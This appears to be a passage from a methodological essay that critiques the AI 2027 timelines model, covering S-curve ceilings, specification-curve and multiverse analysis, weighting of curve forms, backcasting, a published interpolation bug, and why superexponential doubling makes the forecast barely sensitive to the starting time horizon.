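| New normal | The pace of 2024–25 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress keeps speeding up slowly, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
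| METR's trend | The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress follows an S-curve and levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of the six and did not consider them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary, and readers could put in their own. The exercise showed only that someone who is free to choose the curve, and to explain away the data points that don't suit it, can get almost any date. The model's authors did not dispute this. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they wrote that the passage would have been at home on their own blog.

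Eighteen months later, most of the six curves look wrong. A rough conversion from METR's 50% figure suggests that GPT-6 Astra's 80% time horizon was about 7 hours in November 2026. If so, the two fastest curves missed their mid-2026 date by a wide margin, and the new normal curve was too high. METR's long-run trend, which doubles every seven months, was too low at less than 2 hours, as was quadexp at a little over 2 hours. The last gasp curve is barely consistent with the estimate because 7 hours is below its ceiling, but growth should be slowing that close to a ceiling, and the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

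The superexponential curve that titotal fitted to the data came closer than any of these, predicting a little over 5 hours. But a constant doubling time of four months, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, would have given 8 hours. The new data favour fast progress, but they don't yet distinguish a trend that keeps accelerating from one that sped up once.

### The ceiling of an S-curve

The last gasp curve never reaches the target because titotal set the curve's ceiling below the target. AI 2027 had the same problem in reverse, since it set the ceiling in its second forecasting method safely above the target.

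This method began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. AI 2027 forecast when an AI would score 1.5 on it, roughly the level of the best human. The top AI score at the time was about 0.6. The forecast used a logistic curve, which can be written as

score at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and m is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Early data say almost nothing about L. While the score is far below the ceiling, the formula is close to L × e^(−km) × e^(kt), an ordinary exponential in which L and m appear only in combination. A high ceiling with a late midpoint then fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one.

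AI 2027 therefore set the ceiling by judgment, using a bell curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. titotal objected that the test was almost bound to show a small effect, because 1.75 and 2.25 are both well above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the best fit had RE-Bench already close to its maximum, a result that titotal didn't believe either.

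Under the formula, the wait for a score of 1.5 grows sharply as the ceiling approaches 1.5. If the steepness stays the same and the score starts at 0.6, lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 makes the wait about 25% longer. Lowering it to 1.55 nearly doubles the wait, and at 1.5 or below the wait is infinite. METR had estimated the highest achievable score for each task, and AI 2027 calculated an average of 1.67 from those estimates. A ceiling of 1.67 is below the range AI 2027 tested, and it makes the wait about 40% longer than a ceiling of 2.0 does.

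In their reply, the authors defended setting the ceiling by judgment, based on METR's estimates and the scores people had already achieved. They also added the words "within this range" to their claim that the ceiling made little difference. Zvi thought the objection was a nitpick, because a ceiling of 3 instead of 2 would be a fact about the benchmark and wouldn't matter for AI. He's right about any ceiling above the target, but a sweep that never goes below the target can't show whether AI will reach it.

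The ceiling had little effect on the published forecast because the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates for reaching 1.5, using the curve as a guide. Lifland's range ended in January 2031 and Jurkovic's in November 2026. The authors later agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and removed it.

The AI Futures Project's current model still contains a ceiling that the group chose: the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve that levels off above 100%. The group explains that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which it considers unrealistic. This judgment is reasonable, and the group states it openly. But a ceiling above 100% also means that the model reaches full automation as long as progress continues, and varying the other inputs only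 changes the date.

Extrapolating an S-curve can give a wrong forecast even when its ceiling is roughly known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. Some forecasters argued that once scores reach the steep part of the curve, they rise quickly to the ceiling, around 90%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

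### Running every reasonable version

Six curves chosen by a critic are no more representative than one chosen by a forecaster. Social scientists have the same problem when they analyse data. They must decide which observations to drop, which variables to include and which equation to fit, and they can often defend several options at each step. One remedy is to run every reasonable combination and publish all the results.

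*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sets out a procedure for testing how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists every decision and its reasonable options, which must fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate one another. The analyst then runs every combination and plots the results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. To test whether the whole set of results could have come about by chance, the analyst shuffles the data to remove any real effect, reruns every combination, and repeats the process many times.

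Simonsohn and his co-authors tested a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They varied five decisions in the analysis, such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms, which gave 1,728 combinations. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were above zero, but only 37 combinations, about 2%, supported the original finding, roughly the share one would expect if names had no effect. Critics had already published four letters, each with a different analysis in which the effect vanished, and Simonsohn and his co-authors pointed out that nearly 1,700 analyses could have supported such a letter.

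Multiverse analysis is a closely related method that focuses on how researchers prepare their data. Steegen et al. (2016) reanalysed a study that linked women's fertility during the menstrual cycle to their religious and political views. The original researchers had made five choices, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile and whether to treat a woman who is "dating" as single. For religiosity, other reasonable choices gave 120 versions of the data in the first experiment, and only seven showed a statistically significant effect. In the second experiment, 42% of 210 versions did.

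A multiverse can also show which measurements to improve. Many of the differences in the second experiment came from one ambiguous answer option in the question about relationships. Steegen et al. calculate that a clearer question would have cut the number of versions to a third.

The same exercise can be done with the small doubling model. Suppose the trend can start in 2019, 2023 or 2024, and each doubling can take 10% less time than the last, the same time or 10% more. Suppose also that the success rate can be 80%, with a starting horizon of 15 minutes, or 50%, with a starting horizon of 50 minutes. In the resulting 18 versions, AI takes between 16 and 93 months to reach a one-month horizon. It gets there by the end of 2027 in eight of them, though only just in one.

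The choice of starting year has the largest effect. The claim holds in five of the six versions that start the trend in 2024 and in none of the six that start it in 2019. The form of the curve matters somewhat less. The claim holds in four of the six versions with shrinking doubling times, three of the six with constant ones and one of the six with lengthening ones. All 18 versions support the weaker claim that AI reaches a one-month horizon before 2035.

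### When many analysts choose

In these exercises, one team imagines the choices others might have made, but for *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited real analysts. They gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final results.

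The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Together they used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor their ratings of one another's work readily explained the differences in their results.

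Forecasters have far less data than these teams and more freedom in how to use it. Two forecasters could work honestly from METR's figures and reach dates years apart, so an unusual date is only weak evidence that a forecaster aimed for it.

Results can also vary widely because people are answering different questions. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked many teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that this was several hypotheses, since the data covered six policy areas, including pensions, housing and healthcare. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable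 for testing it, rather than to find the best possible test.

Engzell's objection applies to the 18 versions of the small model. Reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success is a different event from reaching it at 80%, so they shouldn't be counted together. Without the 50% versions, the claim about 2027 holds in three of the remaining nine. titotal's table has two columns for a similar reason. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about what a superhuman coder requires, and the difference between their definitions alone moves the date on METR's trend by four years.

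### Giving weights to forms

Three cases out of nine is not a probability of one third, because a count treats every version as equally plausible and depends on which versions the analyst thought to include. Adding a curve whose doublings shrink by 9% would add another case of acceleration without adding a new idea, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude near-duplicates. Steegen et al. would include every plausible option, even those that seem worse than others, but they consider averaging the results only where all the options are plausible. They add that if one option is clearly right, the results from the others are uninformative.

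The alternative is to give each form a probability. Lifland put 45% on constant doublings, 45% on doublings that shrink by 10% each time and 10% on doublings that lengthen by 10%. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. In each Monte Carlo run, the computer draws a form as well as the inputs. The chance that a claim is true is then

P(claim) = sum over all forms of (weight of the form × P(claim if that form is right))

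In the small model, suppose the doubling time has an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months and the target stays at 9.4 doublings. The chance of reaching the target by the end of 2027 is 27% if the doubling time stays constant, 58% if it shrinks with each doubling and 7% if it lengthens. Lifland's weights for the three forms give a combined chance of 39%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the constant form to the shrinking one adds about three points. Readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own only if the forecaster reports the result for each form separately.

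METR's data can't determine how much weight each curve should get. By Bayes' rule, a curve's weight after seeing the data is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the data under that curve, so two curves that fit almost equally well keep nearly the same relative weights. titotal's dispute with AI 2027 is therefore mostly about how plausible the curves were to begin with. titotal saw no justification for giving the superexponential curve a 40% weight. Lifland replied, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary" but that titotal's alternative felt less plausible.

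The authors have since argued more fully that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that a horizon can only become infinite at a finite level of effective compute if it grows superexponentially. They now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. titotal had dismissed infinite horizons as unreasonable. Even if the authors are right about the end point, that doesn't determine when the acceleration begins, and a forecast of a one-month horizon depends on what happens between 15 minutes and one month. Lifland guesses that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months.

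Lifland also checked the curve against his intuitions, using a method others could copy. He estimated how hard some doublings were relative to others, without knowing what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effective compute than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30% less. So a constant rate of 10% was too fast at short horizons relative to long ones. He found no other function that fitted his estimates better and was about as simple, so he kept the old form, with a median of 8%. One person's intuitions are weak evidence, as he accepts, but he couldn't have adjusted them to get a particular date.

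Weighting has since become routine in the group's work. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author weighted three ways of anchoring the forecast of automated coding, and the model combined them.

### Running a model backwards

An equation that gives values for future months can usually give them for past months too. In the small model, the horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025 and halves for every 4.5 months you go back. That gives about 0.14 seconds for mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. METR's figure for GPT-3 is about 2 seconds, 14 times as long. A doubling time of seven months gives about 3 seconds, which is much closer.

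The backcast doesn't refute the small model, because the model took its doubling time from recent data and was bound to do badly in 2020 if progress had sped up since then. But the backcast does rule out the defence that 4.5 months is the normal pace of progress. Anyone who uses the model has to believe that the pace changed and that the change will last.

titotal's most productive backcast concerned a different part of the AI 2027 model, the equation for how much AI speeds up AI research. The equation uses a multiplier, which is 1 if AI gives researchers no help and 2 if it makes them twice as fast. It starts at about 1.1 in 2025 and rises to 8.5, in Lifland's median estimate, when the superhuman coder arrives. Running Jurkovic's version back to 2022, titotal got a speed-up factor of about 0.6. Taken literally, AI tools were making research much slower in 2022 than it would have been without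 them. The authors believed nothing of the kind. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, on the view that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially instead. If x is the share of the way from the start to the superhuman coder, the two formulas are

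published code: 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

| Share of the way | Published code | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The formulas agree at both ends, where the authors had set the values, and differ everywhere between them. A sweep of the starting or final multiplier would not have exposed the mistake, because every run would have followed the wrong path between the two ends. The difference is obvious for negative values of x, where the intended formula falls towards 1 but never goes below it. With about 60 months of progress still to come at the 2024 rate, the published formula is below 1 three months before the starting date.

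The published code overstated how much AI would help along the way, so it predicted the superhuman coder too early. Fixing this bug moved the median date about nine months later. All the corrections together, including this one, moved it more than two years later.

### How much a bad backcast should count

The forecasters think backcasts are useful but shouldn't tightly constrain a forecast. The record of time horizons is short and noisy, and METR stitched it together from three sets of tasks with different properties. They give little weight to anything before GPT-3.5, and they doubt that a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-3 means much. A trend can also change, and then a correct forecast will fit the past badly. Zvi makes a similar point about the superexponential curves. They describe something people expect to happen in the future, so he argues that nobody should expect them to match earlier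 years without special effort.

These are good reasons to tolerate a poor fit when the forecaster has said that something changed, and roughly when. They are weaker when the forecaster has claimed no such change. The authors accept this distinction for the research multiplier. They did not mean to claim any break in its path, so they consider its backcast more important, even though nobody has measured the true values. To check the corrected formula, they collected estimates of past multipliers from six people, themselves included, before looking at the new backcast. The estimates roughly matched the backcast, which shows that the formula now fits the authors' beliefs, unlike the published version.

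A good fit to the past can also be an accident. After the correction, the superexponential curve matched METR's earlier time horizons much better than before, and the authors put this down largely to luck, since they had never tested it. The exponential curve had looked decent before the correction only because its doubling time was too short for the early years and the bug offset this by slowing past progress. Fixing the bug made the exponential curve fit the three earliest points worse and the points from 2024 onwards better.

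A backcast is also a weaker test once forecasters have used it to build the model. The AI Futures Project's newer model starts its simulation in 2012, and its developers looked at backcasts of AI's contribution to research when they chose equations and inputs. Checking backcasts during development should catch errors like the interpolation bug before publication. But a good match with those years would partly reflect the developers' choices, so a fairer test is how well the model predicts data they had not seen.

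## A result that barely responds to its starting point: the AI 2027 model

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. To meet the model's definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built two versions of the model. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons. Critics found that in nearly half of its runs, the forecast date hardly depends on what AI can do today.

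### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The simpler version, time horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which it treats as exact. The target is the horizon at which an AI could do all of a company's coding. Jurkovic estimates 1.5 months, with an 80% range of 16 hours to two years, and Lifland estimates 10 years, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years. These figures are in working time, so 10 years means 20,000 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work and timed against the best people. He raised the figure to 10 years mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were less expert and less familiar with the code.

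The doubling time has a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months. The shape of the curve also varies between runs. In 45% of Lifland's runs and 40% of Jurkovic's, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The model then makes three adjustments. The first adds about four months, because the earliest AI to reach the target may be too slow or too expensive to count as a superhuman coder. The second shortens the wait to allow for AI's help with AI research. In the model, half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI speeds up only the progress in algorithms, by a factor that rises from 1.1 to 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate. With the formula in the published code, total progress averages about 1.9 times its 2024 pace. The third adjustment subtracts about a month, because companies have better models in-house than they have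 released.

With Lifland's median inputs, the calculation goes like this, in months:

| Step | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings, from 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| Add 4 for cost and speed | 77 | 41 |
| Divide by 1.9 for AI's help with research | 40 | 21 |
| Subtract 1.2 for unreleased models | 39 | 20 |
| Arrival, counting from April 2025 | Mid-2028 | December 2026 |

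The table leaves out a slowdown in computing power and hiring that the authors expected from about 2028 or 2029. The full simulation, which draws most of its inputs at random and mixes the forms of curve, gave Lifland a median of August 2027, between the two dates in the table. The choice of curve alone makes a difference of about a year and a half.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The second version starts from the date when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench. Such an AI would still fall short of a superhuman coder in several ways, and the authors estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The first gap is the time horizon, which has to grow from a few hours to a few weeks. After that, the AI has to handle large codebases, work without automatic feedback, manage several connected projects, and learn the specialised work of an AI company. It then has to become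 fast and cheap. The authors also added time for any gaps they had missed. The simulation adds up these times and applies the research speed-up to the total.

Lifland gave this version much more weight. Real programming differs from METR's tasks in many ways, and the simpler version accounts for all of those differences with one number, the target horizon. That is partly why his target was as long as 10 years. He thought it more useful to estimate the differences separately.

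The shape of the curve matters much less here. At the centre of Lifland's ranges, the horizon doubles about five times, from 2.7 hours to 89 hours. With an initial doubling time of three months, those doublings take 15 months if the pace is constant and 12 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The other gaps add about 25 months in both cases.

The date depends instead on how large the forecaster thinks the gaps are. Jurkovic's median estimates add up to 33 months of progress and Lifland's to 43. Those from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose forecasters also filled in the model, add up to 75. FutureSearch expected the AI to need 18 months to learn to work without automatic feedback, compared with six for Lifland and three for Jurkovic. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz gives FutureSearch's overall median as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030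 for Lifland.

This version's answer does change with its inputs, but the 15-minute horizon isn't one of them. The forecasters estimated both when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench and what time horizon it would have by then, so someone who doubts that today's AI is as capable as they thought has no single input to change.

### The 45-month limit

The trouble in the simpler version comes from adding up doublings that keep getting shorter. If the first takes a time T₀ and each one takes a fraction a less time than the last, then n doublings take

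W = T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + T₀(1 − a)² + … + T₀(1 − a)^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − a) gives a second sum that contains all the same terms except the first, plus one new term at the end. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves

aW = T₀ − T₀(1 − a)^n

and therefore

W = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)^n) ÷ a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so W approaches T₀ ÷ a but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and a is 0.1, the limit is 45 months. However many doublings AI needs, it completes them within 45 months of March 2025, which is by December 2028, when the time horizon becomes infinite.

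Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in T₀ ÷ a. They affect only n, and changes in n hardly matter once n is large. The first seven doublings take up more than half of the 45 months, and the infinitely many that follow fit into the rest.

This is why Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree so widely about the target and still get similar dates. Lifland's target of 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. With doublings that shrink this way, going from 15 minutes to even 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, takes only 41 months.

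The earlier small doubling model, with its one-month target, shows the same effect at the other end. The table gives the wait in months for five starting horizons, with nothing else changed.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 | 19 |
| 15 minutes | 42 | 28 |
| 15 seconds | 69 | 36 |
| 15 milliseconds | 114 | 42 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 203 | 45 |

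Light takes about fifteen nanoseconds to cross a room. No task is that short, so an AI with a fifteen-nanosecond horizon could do nothing. With a constant doubling time, it would need 17 years to reach a one-month horizon, and even that estimate is generous. If each doubling took less time than the last, it would get there 16 months after an AI that starts at 15 minutes.

### Running the code from 15 nanoseconds

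Critics found this by running the published code. Peter Johnson changed only the starting horizon and told Lifland that the model was "almost entirely non-sensitive" to the length of task AI can do. titotal cites a similar run by a Reddit user, who cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

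Lifland at first disagreed with Johnson. He thought the medians in Johnson's chart, which ran from 2027 to 2035, were very different. He also thought it reasonable that the most likely date stayed around 2027 or 2028, because he expected investment and hiring to slow in about 2029, so runs that hadn't succeeded by then would be spread over many later years.

The two were describing different parts of the same distribution. With Lifland's median inputs, cutting the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds delays a superhuman coder by about seven years if the doubling time is constant, but by only four months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The runs with shrinking doubling times therefore hardly move, which keeps the peak in place, while the other runs finish much later. If the 45% of runs with shrinking doubling times finish first, the median is the date by which about a tenth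 of the others have also finished. The median can therefore move by eight years even though nearly half the runs hardly move.

Johnson then isolated the superexponential runs and varied the starting value from 15 milliseconds to four hours, a factor of about a million. The resulting distributions were nearly the same. With Lifland's median inputs, the formulas give a difference of about six months, which is small for an input that is meant to describe how capable AI is. Johnson's original statement was too strong for the model as a whole, but it was right about the runs that produce the early dates, and the 2027 forecast depends on those runs.

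Another commenter asked Lifland whether it made sense to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. He conceded that this was probably wrong and edited his first reply. He said that if AI's horizon had started much lower, he would have thought aggressive superexponential growth much less likely. The 45% weight was his judgment about an AI with a 15-minute horizon, but the code applied it to every starting horizon.

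AI 2027 now includes a warning to this effect. In a May 2025 update, Lifland replaced the fixed weight with a schedule in which growth starts out superexponential in only 25% of runs and becomes more likely to turn superexponential as the horizon rises. But the schedule begins at whatever starting horizon the user enters, so anyone who lowers that horizon has to extend the schedule by hand to avoid the old problem.

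### Moving the whole curve

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives a more considered answer. It accepts that the limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, but argues that the critics' test shouldn't change that input alone, because how quickly AI can double its horizon depends on how capable it already is. On this view, a doubling time of 4.5 months belongs to an AI with a 15-minute horizon, and a less capable AI would be on an earlier, slower part of the same curve. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore shift the curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when AI reaches a 15-minute horizon.

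They find this easier to see with a future example. Suppose growth is superexponential and someone repeats the exercise when AI has a 100-year horizon. The doubling time would be much shorter by then. It would make no sense for that person to enter a 15-minute horizon and keep the shorter doubling time, because the horizon was observably doubling more slowly when it was 15 minutes.

Halving the starting horizon in the small model means AI needs one more doubling. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the extra one in effect comes at the end of the series, where doublings take only 1.7 months. It should come at the beginning, as it does on the shifted curve, and take five months.

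For a much lower start, the initial doubling time has to be

T₀ ÷ (1 − a)^m

where m is the number of doublings between the lower start and 15 minutes. From 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, m is 35.8, so the first doubling takes 196 months, or more than 16 years. Reaching 15 minutes takes 159 years, and the remaining 28 months bring the total to about 162. The forecast has gone from almost no response to an enormous one. From 15 seconds, the shifted curve takes 67 months, close to the 69 months with a constant doubling time.

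The 162 years is not a figure to take seriously, and the authors say it is unclear what a one-millisecond horizon would mean. A better test starts from a short horizon that AI really had. METR estimates that GPT-3, from mid-2020, had a horizon of about two seconds. Someone who had entered two seconds at that time, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, would have forecast that a one-month horizon would arrive in the second half of 2023, which was years too early. The shifted curve, with a first doubling of 11.4 months, gives mid-2028, which is still plausible. This comparison shows that the authors are right about which inputs have to move together, though it isn't a fair forecasting record, since nobody in 2020 knew the curve.

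The reply therefore answers the charge that the equation makes today's abilities irrelevant. It doesn't fully excuse the published model, which had separate settings for the starting horizon and the doubling time and no warning to change both. The reply also doesn't show that the curve is right, because moving the curve sideways doesn't change its shape, which depends on a.

The original model held *a* at exactly 10% in every superexponential run. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the authors crudely chose a value that seemed "roughly reasonable" and attached no uncertainty to it. He had told Johnson in 2025 that he had tried varying *a* and thought, from a quick look at the results, that it made little difference. The May update added uncertainty about *a*, which moved the median by only about a month.

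That effect is small because spreading an input around its old central value makes some dates earlier and others later, and these changes largely cancel in the median. Moving the central value changes the result much more. With Lifland's 10-year target and no adjustments, AI needs 51 months to reach the target if a is 5%, 37 months if it is 10% and 22 months if it is 20%. The horizon becomes infinite after 90, 45 and 22.5 months respectively. A forecaster who chose 5% instead of 10% would have moved the infinite horizon from the end of 2028 to September 2032.

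### Whether time horizons should become infinite

The model's superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, which titotal treated as a mistake. AI 2027's authors reply that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which only superexponential growth can reach. METR's researchers made the same point when they introduced the measure.

METR defines a task's length as the time that people take to complete it, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to do whatever people can do. The objection that there are always harder tasks misses this definition because it treats length as a measure of difficulty. titotal argued that an infinite horizon would mean completing a task that takes a person an infinite time, and that even a thousand-year horizon describes an extraordinarily powerful system. That is correct, but AI 2027 forecasts extraordinarily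 powerful systems.

AI 2027 itself raised a more serious objection in a footnote. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person would, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. If a very capable AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it drops below 80% at some length, and the horizon is finite. AI 2027 concluded that it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite, or how much could be inferred from that about growth in the range being forecast.

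In the later reply, the authors consider three ways that longer tasks could affect the success rate of an AI with better planning skills than people. The rate could rise, fall but level off above 80%, or eventually fall below 80%. They think the first two are much more likely than the third, partly because their definition gives the AI time and computing power in proportion to the length of the task. The AI therefore has more room to recover from mistakes on a long task.

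They support this with a thought experiment about a human programmer who runs 100 times faster. Suppose that an ordinary programmer completes a given task in the normal time with probability p. The fast one can make 100 attempts in that time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^100

The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds exceeds 80% as long as p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, is above about 1.6%. For a programmer running a million times faster, who can make a million attempts, p only has to be above about 1.6 in a million. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise success. Those are strong assumptions for a project that takes years. A programmer who misunderstands what the customer wants may fail 100 times for the same reason. The argument makes very long horizons more plausible, but it doesn't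 establish infinite ones.

AI 2027 also argues that each doubling of the task length an AI can handle should get easier, because longer tasks call for different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires learning a great deal more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction. Those skills help with every part of a long project, so an AI that has them for one long task should have most of what it needs for a longer one. titotal doubted that this holds for AI. There are many tutorials and worked examples for short tasks, and an amateur who copies them can often do a week's job, but a year's job takes someone with years of experience. An AI that learns from examples would find few that cover a year of work.

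A working month is about 4.4 doublings longer than a working day, so with the 10% figure, the model implies that going from one month to two takes 37% less progress than going from one day to two. Some programmers will find this plausible and others won't, but neither group has measurements to support its view.

The authors also made a third argument, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which they took as a further sign of acceleration. They withdrew it after titotal showed that the shorter delays were evidence against acceleration, because they make progress look faster than it was. If a company releases one model seven months after training it, and another, trained two years later, after one month, the public sees the two models 18 months apart instead of 24.

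Johnson also objected to the use of METR's data. Horizons had grown faster in 2024 than before, and AI 2027 cited this as evidence for superexponential growth. But the model also assumes that AI is already speeding up research. If that speed-up explains the faster growth, the same data can't also support a second source of acceleration. Lifland answered that the two mechanisms are different, because one determines how much progress a doubling requires and the other determines how quickly progress happens. They are different, but Johnson's objection was about whether the same data could be evidence for both. The authors have since said that the data provide little support for superexponential growth compared with their conceptual arguments.

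Lifland has become more confident in superexponential growth anyway. In the August 2026 AXRP interview, he gave it a weight of about 90%, with a wide range of possible rates. Some of these rates are so slow that the curve is almost exponential in practice. If each doubling takes 1% less progress than the last, he pointed out, there are too few doublings on the way for the effect to build up.

He also said that if AI is on its way to an infinite horizon, the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each AI's results should become less steep over time, because AI will be gaining most on the longest tasks. Lifland said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

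The recent doubling times don't show much shortening either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for METR's 50% horizon in 2025. The AXRP interview gives horizons of about 14 hours at the time of recording and roughly two hours a year before, which imply a doubling time of about 4.3 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, three doublings would have cut the doubling time from 3.5 months to about 2.5. The comparison is rough, because the two periods overlap and Lifland gave the earlier figure from memory. The model also ties horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time, so a slowdown in investment could hide an underlying acceleration. Still, these figures are not evidence for a rate as high as 10% at these horizons. They have less bearing on Lifland's current view, since he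 expects the acceleration to become substantial only at horizons of weeks or months.

Even if the infinite-horizon argument is right, it shows only that a is above zero, not that it is 10%. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asked whether someone with different intuitions would be just as justified in putting the infinite horizon in 2045. In the small model, that date requires each doubling to take a little under 2% less time than the one before. AI would then reach a one-month horizon in 39 months, compared with 42 if the doubling time were constant, so METR could hardly distinguish the two trends for several years. Lifland called this dependence on intuition unavoidable until forecasters can agree on a trend to extend and on what its levels mean.

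### What the corrections did to the date

The authors corrected much more than the treatment of the starting horizon. Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes in the May 2025 update, and AI 2027 lists their effects on the median date, in months:

| Change | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as easy ideas run out | +13 | +8 |
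| Superexponential growth becomes likelier at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | +3 | +2 |
| A larger central estimate of that share | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about a | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The separate effects don't add up exactly, because each comes from a random simulation of 5,000 runs.

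The largest correction concerns how research productivity affects algorithmic progress. In the first version, if AI made researchers twice as productive, algorithms improved twice as fast. Lifland now considers this a plain error. An AI that would double the pace of research today would achieve less in a few years, when people and other AIs have already found the easy improvements. The corrected version assumes that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, so researchers have to keep doing more to maintain the pace.

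These changes moved Lifland's median for time horizon extension from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the interpolation bug that titotal had found moved it another nine months, to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

A superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027 in the original model, but not in the corrected one. Both models gave a serious chance of one by then, and the authors say that this was the claim they cared about. But a 30% chance still depends on the weight given to superexponential growth, and none of these corrections tested that weight against data. Lifland wrote in reply to titotal that someone who was very confident in ordinary exponential growth would think a superhuman coder by 2027 much less likely, but would still put the chance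 above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model.

### When a flat response is a fault

Some forecasts should barely respond to their starting point. The opening date of a power station already under construction hardly depends on today's demand for electricity, because construction takes the same time regardless. An analyst who finds a flat response should look for a similar real-world process, one whose duration doesn't depend on the starting point. The 45 months in AI 2027 come from adding up a series, not from such a process, and the authors believed that a less capable AI would take longer.

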